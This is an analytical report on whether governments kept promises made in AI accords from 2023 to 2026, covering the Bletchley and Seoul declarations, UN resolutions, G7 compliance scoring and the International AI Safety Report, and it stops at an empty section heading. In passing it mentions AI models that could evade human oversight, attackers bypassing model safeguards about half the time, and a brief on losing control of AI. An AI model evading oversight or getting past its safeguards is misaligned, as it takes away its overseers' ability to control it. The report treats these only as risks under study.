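# Follow-through on international AI declarations and accords, 2023–2026

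## What did governments promise about AI?

Between October 2023 and August 2025, governments agreed on a series of international texts on artificial intelligence (AI), including political declarations, a code of conduct, United Nations resolutions and one treaty. In this report, an AI accord is any declaration, statement, code, resolution or treaty on AI that two or more governments have agreed to, whether or not it is legally binding. Most accords contain several commitments, which are promises specific enough for an observer to judge separately.

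Three of the nine accords in the table came from a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a survey by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, the summits became the central venue for international collaboration on governing AI. The other six accords came from the G7 group of large economies, the UN General Assembly, the Council of Europe and a meeting between two presidents.

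| Date | Accord | Parties | Legal status | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Seven countries and the EU | Voluntary guidance | Propose tools for monitoring whether AI developers follow eleven recommended actions |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China and the US, and the EU | Political declaration | Cooperate on the risks of the most advanced AI and support a research network |
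| 21 March 2024 | UN resolution 78/265 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | Non-binding resolution | Promote safe AI for development and narrow digital divides |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | Political declaration | Support AI safety institutes and link them together |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Political declaration | Work out thresholds at which AI risks become severe |
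| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution 78/311 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | Non-binding resolution | Help developing countries build AI capacity |
| 5 September 2024 (opened for signature) | Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, UK, US, Canada and Japan | Treaty, binding on those that ratify once it is in force | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
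| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | US and China | Political statement | Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 26 August 2025 | UN resolution 79/325 | UN General Assembly, without a vote | Resolution, with effect inside the UN | Create a scientific panel and an annual dialogue |

### The promises in more detail

The members of the G7 are the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy, and the European Union (EU) also takes part (Crouse, *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, 2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* consists mostly of eleven actions for companies and other developers. They should, for example, test their systems for dangerous capabilities before release, publish reports on what the systems can and cannot do, and guard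 the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The governments themselves mainly promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools, in consultation with the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and other bodies. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders called on developers to commit to the code and told their ministers to draw up a work plan by the end of that year.

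Two days later a much wider group met at Bletchley. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The governments resolved to identify and understand the risks of such models and "as appropriate act" on them, and to support an international network of scientific research on frontier safety. They also set out to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies in each country, while acknowledging that national approaches might differ. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

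A smaller group went further at the same summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a separate discussion among ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China did not take part. The same ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration six months later, which suggests that a consistent group of governments supported the safety-testing work from the start.

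The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both Seoul texts. In the Declaration, the leaders supported efforts already under way to set up AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that study and test AI models. In an annex, they stated an ambition to link key partners in an international network. The next day, 27 countries backed a ministers' statement. The list of countries includes Mexico and New Zealand, which are new, but not Brazil, China or Ireland, which were all present at Bletchley. The ministers' statement is most specific about severe risks, such as a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon or one that could evade human oversight. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals"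 before the Paris summit.

That wording is cautious. The UK government's press release on the same statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, is much bolder, saying that nations "signed up to developing proposals". Someone who read only the press release would expect a set of proposals, when the statement suggests only that governments will try. Gaps this large are a reason to take commitments from the accords themselves rather than from their publicity.

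The UN General Assembly passed two AI resolutions in 2024, each reflecting its sponsor's interests. The United States led the March resolution, and more than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. That resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), mostly encourages developing national rules, testing systems and sharing technology, but a stronger clause calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. China introduced the July resolution, which had over 140 co-sponsors according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) describes its central aim as closing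 the gap in AI capability between and within countries, chiefly by strengthening developing ones. The American Society of International Law noted that the resolution also provides for a report by the Secretary-General on the difficulties developing countries face, and that it does not cover military uses.

The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, set up a scientific panel of 40 people, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce one summary report a year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is to meet for up to two days in Geneva in 2026 and again in New York in 2027. Both cover only civilian AI.

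The shortest of the nine accords concerns military AI. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser told journalists that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

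The promises across the nine accords can be divided into deliverables and behavioural constraints. A deliverable is a promised product that anyone can check exists, such as a report, a meeting or an institution like the UN panel. A behavioural constraint is a promise to do or refrain from something when the party might otherwise have chosen differently. The clause on AI systems that violate human rights is a behavioural constraint, and so is the nuclear statement, at least if one thinks that either country might some day prefer to hand the decision to a machine.

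### Declarations, treaties and the steps between signing and being bound

A political declaration records what governments intend, while a treaty creates obligations under international law. The difference usually shows in the verbs. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", while the articles of the Council of Europe convention set out what its parties "shall" do. A government can abandon a declaration without notice by no longer acting on it, but a party leaving the convention has to give formal notice and remains bound for at least three months afterwards.

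UN resolutions fit neither description neatly. The General Assembly can generally only make recommendations to member states, which is why its resolutions use phrases such as "encourages" and "calls upon". But it can make decisions about the UN's own organisation, so its decision to create the scientific panel needed no further consent from any government.

The convention is the only treaty of the nine. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU, and it drafted the text together with outside countries such as the United States, Japan and Canada. The Council of Europe presents it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. A state becomes bound by it in stages:

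1. Signature. A representative signs the text, which expresses support but, under this convention, does not yet bind the state. Canada and Japan, for instance, signed on 11 February 2025.
2. Ratification. The state, or the EU, formally consents to be bound, usually after its parliament has approved, and deposits a document to that effect with the Council of Europe's Secretary General. Some countries call the same step acceptance or approval.
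3. Entry into force. From this date the treaty binds those that have ratified it.

The signature dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which has a separate column for each of the three stages. A country can have a date in the first column and blanks in the other two for years.

A treaty's final clauses set how many ratifications it needs. Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts only towards the total of five. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the last required ratification arrived on 10 January, the waiting period would end on 10 April and the treaty would take effect on 1 May. Each state that ratifies later goes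 through the same waiting period.

An accord's legal force is a poor guide to how much it requires, though. The convention typically requires parties to "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so a state whose laws already suffice need not change anything. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party chooses whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The 2025 UN resolution requires almost nothing of states by comparison, but it specifies a number of members, a length of term and a yearly report, all of which an outsider can check.

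### Follow-through and effect

Saying that an accord "worked" can mean that the parties kept their promise, that their behaviour changed, or that the accord caused the change. An accord can meet one of these tests and fail another. Because the Lima statement uses the word "maintain", both countries have kept their promise without changing their behaviour if they left nuclear decisions to humans before November 2024 and still do. In that case, the statement need not have caused anything.

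Behaviour can also change in the promised direction for reasons unrelated to the accord. The leaders at Seoul supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create safety institutes. A government that opened an institute the next year would have acted as promised, but it might have settled the plan and budget before the summit.

A government can also break a promise and still do more than it would have done without it. For example, if a government promises to test ten AI models a year, tests six, and would otherwise have tested two, it has broken its commitment, but the accord has still tripled the number of tests.

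Follow-through means what the parties did after agreeing, whether or not the agreement caused it. Effect means the difference the agreement made. Establishing follow-through on a deliverable takes little more than the promise, the deadline and the product. A change in behaviour is harder to establish because it requires knowing what the parties were doing beforehand, which in military matters is often secret. Effect is the hardest to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the accord, which nobody can observe. The best available substitutes are comparisons, such as between signatories and similar countries that stayed out, but these mislead whenever the signatories already meant to act.

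The rate of follow-through is often enough for forecasting. A company can use it to estimate whether a promised standard will appear next year without knowing why governments follow through. A diplomat deciding whether a new declaration is worth the effort also needs to know why governments kept their earlier promises.

### Why a forecaster would want a rate

Suppose a commuter wonders whether tomorrow's 8:10 train will be late. Over the past year it was late on 50 of 250 weekday mornings, or 20 per cent. The 250 mornings are the reference class, the set of past cases to which she compares the new one. The 20 per cent is the base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If snow is forecast, she could instead use the year's ten snowy mornings, when the train was late six times, or 60 per cent. Those mornings are more like tomorrow, but there are so few of them that one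 or two flukes would change the rate a lot.

The difficulty is worse with a new line that has been open for a week. Two of its first five trains ran late, so she could take 40 per cent as the rate. Or she could use the old line's 20 per cent, which is based on a long record but on different track and drivers. A rate taken from another case like this is called a borrowed base rate.

Forecasters who deal with AI accords try to judge, for example, whether the signatories of a new declaration will publish a promised report on time or accept a limit on what they build. The declaration's wording is weak evidence, since governments write such texts to sound resolute. Forecasters can instead start from the rate at which governments followed through on past commitments, then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the case.

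Agreements on arms, trade and the environment supply many more cases than AI does, but their rates of follow-through may not apply to AI. AI systems can change a great deal between a promise and its deadline, and companies, not the governments that sign, control much of the conduct in question. The AI record is also small, and its cases are not independent. The United States is among the parties, sponsors or signatories of all eight accords from 2023 and 2024, so one change in US policy could alter the outcome of several at once. The eight therefore provide less information than eight unrelated accords would. Computing any rate also requires deciding what counts as keeping a promise to act "as appropriate".

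## How can compliance with a vague declaration be measured?

Compliance with a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to measure because a government that does nothing about the risks of frontier AI can say that no action was appropriate. The Bletchley Declaration uses this phrase and names nobody who could overrule such a claim. Two other phrases in the declaration raise similar problems.

The parties to the Declaration resolved to "intensify and sustain our cooperation". To prove that they had failed to sustain it, a critic would have to show that cooperation had stopped, and a single surviving working group might be enough to refute her. Measuring whether they had intensified it requires a starting level, which the Declaration does not give. "Intensify" could also mean more meetings, more money or more shared test results, and one of these could rise while another fell in the same year.

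The countries also said they would focus on "building respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches may differ. A strict licensing law and a page of voluntary advice to companies would both satisfy that phrase if each referred to risk. Even a government that repealed its AI rules could call the result risk-based if it had concluded that the risks were small.

At the end of the Bletchley Declaration, the governments say they look forward to "meeting again in 2024". This is barely a promise, but it specifies an event and a year, so anyone could tell by the end of 2024 whether they had met. The same is true of the "State of the Science" report on frontier AI that the UK government described to Parliament after the summit.

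### The Toronto method

The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto have long scored compliance with promises like these. The G7 group, a network of scholars, students and professionals with volunteer analysts, has published a compliance report every year since 1996. The G20 group covers 19 countries and the EU. The African Union joined the G20 in 2023, but the scores below exclude it.

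Analysts first count the commitments in a summit's documents and then choose some to assess. *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni 2024) covers 20 of 653 commitments, and *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026) covers 20 of 148. For the G20's New Delhi summit of September 2023, the G20 Research Group chose nine of 290. The group looks for commitments that matter to the summit and the world, but it also requires that analysts can measure performance and that members can comply to some degree within a year. The one-year condition makes sense for an annual report, but it tends to exclude promises that take longer to carry out, which may include many of the hardest.

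For each chosen commitment, the analysts then write a small rulebook. They define the main words, in some cases with the help of the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020), and state what a member must do to earn each of three scores:

- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for a failure to comply, or for action against the commitment

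Next they search public documents and news reports for actions taken within a fixed window that opens just after the summit. An interim report covers the first part of the window, and a final report covers all of it. For the New Delhi summit, the full window ran from 11 September 2023 to 10 October 2024.

Finally, they average the members' scores and convert the average to a percentage:

percentage = 100 × (average score + 1) ÷ 2

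If 18 of 20 members score +1 and two score 0, the average is 18 ÷ 20 = +0.90, which converts to 95 per cent. Only 90 per cent of members complied fully, but the other two still contributed half marks. It is easy to mistake the converted score for the share of members that kept the promise. A score of 50 per cent could mean that every member complied partly, or that half complied fully and the rest did nothing.

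### What earned full marks for New Delhi

At New Delhi the G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI", saying this would help unlock AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and reduce its risks. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave this commitment an average score of +0.90 (95 per cent), with Argentina and Mexico at 0 and every other member at +1. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members +1 by the end of the assessment window, raising the average to +1.00 (100 per cent).

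The rulebook set a low bar for compliance. A member scored +1 if it took action both to promote cooperation on AI and to further discussion of AI governance, and 0 if it acted only on cooperation. Supporting earlier efforts counted as promoting cooperation, and verbal affirmation could count as action.

Australia's entry, for example, credits the country with signing the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul texts, joining a US-led declaration on military AI, and discussing AI with the EU and the UK. It also credits Australia for a symposium on AI ethics that its embassy in South Korea helped to organise, and for the two UN resolutions of 2024. Those resolutions passed without a vote, so any UN member that did not object could have claimed the same credit. Brazil's entry opens with a speech in which President Lula asked for developing countries to have a part in writing the rules.

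By this standard, a member could hardly fail unless it stayed out of international discussion of AI for thirteen months. The perfect score is good evidence that all 20 members took part in such discussion, but almost no evidence that anyone shared AI's benefits more fairly or reduced its risks. It also can't help a forecaster tell reliable governments from unreliable ones, since China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States all have the same mark as Australia.

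Counting the signing of the Bletchley Declaration as compliance with the New Delhi promise is also circular for a study of AI accords, because it treats one accord as evidence that governments follow through on another. Governments could score 100 per cent by issuing a new declaration every year, each promising more cooperation, without changing anything that they or the companies do. However, the analysts scored what the leaders had promised, which was to talk, and the leaders kept that promise.

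Argentina's rise from 0 to +1 shows how much the score depends on the analyst. In the interim report, the analyst counted UN resolution 78/265 only as cooperation and found no strong action on governance. But the same entry lists Argentina's October 2023 conference, which was partly about guidelines for regulating AI in the region. A more generous analyst might have given full marks for that alone. In the final report, the same analyst counted the UN resolutions towards governance as well.

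The final entry also credits Argentina with "drafting and signing" the Council of Europe convention, but the event it lists is the adoption of the text on 17 May 2024, more than three months before any country could sign. Argentina might still deserve the +1 for taking part in the drafting. But the last five percentage points of the G20's perfect score came partly from new events and partly from reinterpreting earlier ones.

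Much of the evidence consists of government announcements and statements that the members themselves agreed on. These are adequate proof that a meeting took place but weak proof that it led to anything, and a government with a busy press office will produce more of them. The G7 group invites corrections and says it can revise its scores if new material turns up, which helps with mistakes but less with things that governments never publish.

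Some of the actions would have happened without the promise. Argentina's first item is a seminar on web accessibility and AI, held with a regional telecommunications body on 20 September 2023. It was the third in a series and came ten days after the New Delhi summit ended, so the organisers had very probably planned it before the summit. The rulebook allows such actions to count, because promoting something does not require a new initiative.

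One way to deal with the problem is to score ambition separately. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic, 2000), an early study for the Toronto group, scored ambition partly by whether a promise maintained the status quo or changed it. Promises beginning "We will continue to" counted as maintaining it. On that test, "sustain our cooperation" is an unambitious promise and "intensify" a more ambitious one, although both appear in the same sentence.

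### The scores for G7 promises on AI

The G7's AI promises since 2023 have also scored well, though not always perfectly. The table sets them beside the New Delhi score.

| Summit | Promise | Members at +1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | Set up the Hiroshima AI process for discussing generative AI | All | 100% |
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussion of AI governance | 20 of 20 | +1.00 (100%) |
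| G7 Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 7 of 8 | +0.88 (94%) |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 6 of 8 | +0.75 (88%) |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 6 of 8 | +0.75 (88%) |

The Hiroshima figure comes from *G7 AI Governance* by Kirton (2025), the G7 group's director. It is not among the 20 scores that Hazra and Bisagni published for that summit. The closest match there is a promise to increase trust in the "digital ecosystem", which scored +0.88. The Apulia figure comes from *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* by Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), and the two Kananaskis figures come from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen. A third promise from the Kananaskis statement on AI also scored +0.88, but it concerns digital divides in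 general.

The promises in the table differ, and so do the scoring rules, so the scores don't show a decline in reliability. For full marks on the Apulia promise, a G7 member needed at least four "strong actions", such as retraining programmes or funding for research on how AI changes work. Attending meetings and expressing support counted as weak actions, which could never earn more than a 0. France fell short of full marks. If the New Delhi analysts had applied the Apulia standard, some of their perfect scores might have been lower, even with no change in what the governments did.

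*G7 France* reports a similar pattern for digital promises more broadly, with compliance scores of 97 per cent for 2023, 94 per cent for 2024 and 83 per cent for promises made in 2025. The 2025 score covers only about half a year, to December, so governments had less time to comply.

The choice of which promises to score limits what any of these numbers can show. Kirton calculates average compliance of 92 per cent for AI promises between 2018 and 2023, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. His average covers four of the 32 AI promises he counts for those years. Leaders made another 25 at Apulia, of which Rudolph and MacKellar appear to have scored two, the one in the table and one on closing digital divides.

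None of the five promises in the table clearly constrains behaviour. Governments promised to hold discussions, support workers, spend money and use AI, all of which they had their own reasons to do. A forecaster could reasonably use the scores to predict whether the G7 will hold another round of talks, but not whether it will stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

The Toronto scale can record failure when a promise is concrete enough. At Kananaskis, the leaders promised to develop a roadmap for trading critical minerals under common standards, including a set of minimum criteria. That commitment scored −0.38 (31 per cent), the lowest of the 20 commitments. Their vaguer commitment to "peace and stability in the Middle East" scored +0.63. The comparison covers only one summit, but it suggests that a government can improve its score by making less precise promises.

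### A scoring rule for AI accords

For every AI accord scored in the rest of this report, the scorer names an outcome that would break the promise and that an outsider could observe before looking at any evidence. If there is no such outcome, the scorer marks the commitment as impossible to judge, however much the parties have done. The promise to act "as appropriate" fails this test. A scorer using the Toronto method would probably find some action to reward, but a promise that nobody can break should not raise the measured compliance rate.

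The scorer then puts each commitment in one of four classes:

- A report is a document that someone must publish, such as the UN scientific panel's yearly summary.
- An institution is a body that must exist and do its work, such as the panel itself.
- A procedure is an activity, such as a meeting, a consultation or regular monitoring.
- A behavioural constraint, as defined earlier, governs how a party acts, as in the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons.

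Reports, institutions and meetings are all deliverables as defined earlier, but separating them is useful because a government may find it easier to hold a meeting than to keep an institution running. A sentence that promises an institution and a report contains two commitments. Several verbs with the same object, as in "intensify and sustain our cooperation", make one commitment with several parts.

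Each commitment then receives one of five scores.

| Score | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | Everything promised happened, by the deadline if there was one |
| Partly kept | Some of it happened, or all of it happened late |
| Not kept | The deadline passed without anything that fits the wording, or a party did the opposite |
| Not yet due | The deadline has not passed |
| Impossible to judge | No observable outcome would break the promise, or the evidence is secret |

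The Toronto groups score each member, but this rule scores a joint promise once to avoid counting the same event twenty times. Twenty scores of +1 can rest on much of the same evidence. The entries for Argentina and Australia, for example, share the same two UN resolutions and the same G20 ministerial statements. A group score can hide a single member that broke the promise, so any such member has to be named in the discussion of the score.

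Every commitment gets a lenient and a strict score. A lenient reader accepts the parties' own account of what they did, overlooks a delay of up to six months, allows a substitute that serves the same purpose, and ignores any part of the promise that nobody can test. A strict reader requires all the parties to deliver every part on time, and scores a promise below "kept" if any part is untestable. If the promise concerns the parties' conduct, the strict reader also requires confirmation from someone else. A published report needs no such confirmation, because anyone can open it.

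The gap between the two scores roughly shows how much disagreement between scorers could matter. It may understate the effect, because one person who misunderstands a text can get both scores wrong. A second, independent scorer would be a better check, and the definitions above should be specific enough for a reader to take that role.

Neither reader deducts marks if the parties would have acted anyway, because that would measure effect instead of follow-through. But governments often promise what they already intend to do, which inflates the rate of follow-through. This matters little when forecasting another promise of the same kind, but a great deal when the promise goes against a government's existing plans, so the evidence should include when the work began as well as when it ended.

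To turn the scores into a rate, "kept" counts as one and "partly kept" as a half, as on the Toronto scale:

rate = (kept + ½ × partly kept) ÷ (kept + partly kept + not kept)

Suppose an accord contains ten commitments, of which four are kept, two partly kept, one not kept, one not yet due and two impossible to judge. If partly kept commitments count as half, the compliance rate for the seven that are due and can be judged is (4 + 1) ÷ 7, or 71 per cent. Leaving out the two that cannot be judged may hide either successes or failures. If the parties had kept both, the rate would be 7 ÷ 9, or 78 per cent, and if they had broken both, it would be 5 ÷ 9, or 56 per cent. Reports should therefore always give the number of commitments left out alongside the rate.

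### One promise and two readers

The Bletchley governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier AI and to "broaden it with further countries". This commitment is procedural because it requires continuing activity but no particular document or body. The governments would break the promise to sustain cooperation if they stopped meeting jointly, and the promise to broaden it if no new country joined. There is no similar test for whether cooperation has intensified, because there is no starting level to compare it with.

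The Declaration sets no deadline. To keep the example short, the evidence here stops at the end of February 2025, just after the Paris summit.

| Part of the promise | Evidence | Lenient reader | Strict reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustain | Summits in Seoul and Paris, but not every Bletchley party backed the resulting texts | Kept | Partly kept |
| Intensify | More summits and statements, but no starting level for comparison | Left out | Impossible to judge |
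| Broaden | New Zealand joined the Declaration; Mexico and New Zealand backed the Seoul ministers' statement | Kept | Partly kept |
| Whole commitment | | Kept | Partly kept |

A lenient reader would readily conclude that the governments kept cooperating, because they met twice more within sixteen months and New Zealand joined the Declaration. On this reading, disagreement over the wording of a summit statement does not end cooperation.

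The strict reader asks whether all the parties stayed involved. Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the Seoul ministers' list. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom rejected the summit's statement, which Kirton says the EU, the African Union and 62 countries accepted. The strict reader therefore no longer has evidence that the whole group sustained the cooperation it had promised. These five countries may still have cooperated, because a government can decline to back a text and still send officials to the meeting.

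He is similarly unsure whether cooperation became broader, because the answer depends on which list one counts. The Declaration itself gained a country, but the Seoul ministers' list gained two and lost three compared with Bletchley, leaving 27 countries instead of 28. "Not kept" would be too harsh, since new partners had joined.

In a compliance rate, the lenient score would count as one and the strict score as a half. Both readers have the same facts about Seoul and Paris, but they disagree about whether "our cooperation" means cooperation among some of the governments or all of them, which the Declaration doesn't specify.

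## Was the scientific report promised at Bletchley delivered?

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI. An interim version came out in time for the next summit, in May 2024, and the full report followed in January 2025. A second edition came out in February 2026 without the backing of the United States.

### What was due, and from whom

The promise appears in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement it issued as summit chair on 2 November 2023, separately from the Bletchley Declaration. The statement records that the countries at the summit "have agreed to support the development" of an independent report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses. The report was due "ahead of the next AI Safety Summit" and was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations.

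The UK took on most of the work. Its science department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group, according to the UK government's summary of the summit. The UK also promised to provide a secretariat. The other countries were to send representatives to an Expert Advisory Panel. The statement lists the EU and 29 countries, which are the Declaration's original 28 plus Mexico.

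In a speech that the UK government (2023) published the same day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that every country had committed to nominate experts. He said he had proposed the panel the week before, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. The UK therefore wanted the report before other countries agreed to it at Bletchley, and might well have gone ahead with fewer partners.

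### The editions so far

The table lists everything the project has published. The number of experts includes advisers and panel members as well as writers.

| Date | Publication | Writers, besides the chair | All experts | Who nominated the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | 17 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| 29 January 2025 | First full report | 30 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
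| October 2025 | First Key Update | 18 | Not stated | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | 13 | Not stated | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | 33 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

The deadline was the Seoul summit, which opened on 21 May 2024, and only the interim report met it. In his foreword to that report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) said that his team was still working towards a final version. The final version came eight months after Seoul, in time for the Paris summit.

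The first full report was slightly out of date when it appeared. The writers finished it on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which outperformed all earlier models on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note to the *International AI Safety Report* about the results, including one he had thought out of reach until recently.

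Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that AI was moving too quickly for one publication a year, so the team began to publish shorter updates. The first covered new capabilities and their risks. In the second, on safeguards, Bengio and colleagues noted that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's defences about half the time.

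The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly to complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel. No third edition or further update appears to have come out by early October 2026. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, which released a preliminary report in July (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026) and a brief on losing control of AI in September (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

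### How the report is made

The writers are mostly academics and researchers at independent institutes. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed drafts of the sections in their fields. The team then combined the drafts and sent the result to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers and the chair decided which comments to accept.

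Industry and governments both commented on the draft of the first edition, though neither had a veto. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products the report assesses, and some members of the advisory panel worked in government ministries. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* therefore goes too far in claiming that neither industry nor governments had any influence over the content.

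The IPCC's member governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, a slow process that makes it hard for them to dispute the summary afterwards. Governments never approved the text of the AI report in this way, and every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views. This makes the report quicker to write and harder for governments to weaken, but it also leaves them free to ignore it.

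The project's rules, which the UK government (2024) published in February, call for a collaborative effort to reach consensus and allow members to record dissenting views. The interim report has a page headed "Differing views", but the contents lists of the two full editions have no such heading.

The ban on policy recommendations probably helps keep governments with opposed policies on the same panel. For instance, the writers can report that a safeguard often fails, but they can't recommend that companies stop releasing models that depend on it.

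The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, runs the report's secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The contributor pages list ten secretariat staff for the first full edition and fourteen for the second, but give no budget. The UK has agreed with the other countries to provide the secretariat until they find a long-term home for the report. Until then, the series could end if the UK government withdrew its support.

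### Which governments backed each edition

A government backs the report by nominating someone to the advisory panel and allowing itself to be listed. This involves little more than giving advice, although panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page.

The 29 countries listed in the Bletchley statement and New Zealand each nominated someone for the interim report, and the same 30 backed the first full edition. Brazil, China and Ireland were among them, so they kept cooperating on the science even though they did not join the Seoul ministers' statement.

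The United States did not back the 2026 edition. It nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce for both earlier reports, but it is the only one of the 30 countries missing from the new list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) gives the number of nations as 29. Bengio said when it was published that US officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

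This change is easy to miss. The International AI Safety Report (2026) office described the panel in its press release as having nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That is correct, because 29 countries and three organisations make 32, but a hurried reader could conclude that more than 30 countries took part.

The US government has not given a clear reason. It may have objected to something in the text, but a broader policy is more likely. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States had opposed all multilateral efforts to govern AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In February 2026 it was also one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).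 The US was named on the first full edition, but that is weak evidence that it later changed its mind about the science, because the writing was finished while Biden was still president.

The US government, which has the most leverage over the large American AI companies, no longer backs the report. The loss is mostly political, since researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped write the 2026 edition and those companies still reviewed it.

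### Did anyone use it?

Here, a government counts as using the report if it bases a rule or decision on one of its findings. Most of the public evidence shows something weaker. The report's organisers presented the interim version in Seoul and the full one in Paris. The UK posted summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish on 18 February 2025, about a week after the Paris summit ended. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who wrote a foreword to the second edition, hoped it would help countries shape their national strategies. Australia's industry department put the same edition on its website (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025)).

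This evidence shows that governments spread the report, but not that any of them acted differently because of it. Even a sentence in a summit text welcoming the report would only show that the drafters knew of it. Better evidence would be a regulator taking a risk threshold from the report, or a minister citing one of its findings to justify a law.

Policy changed while the series was running. The 2026 edition notes that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. The fact that the report describes these changes does not show that it caused them.

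The UK also promised in the original statement that the analysis would inform the UN's advisory body on AI. That body recommended a UN scientific panel in September 2024, four months after the interim report came out. The report may have been a model for the panel, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it was, since the IPCC was an obvious model too.

### A first step or a substitute?

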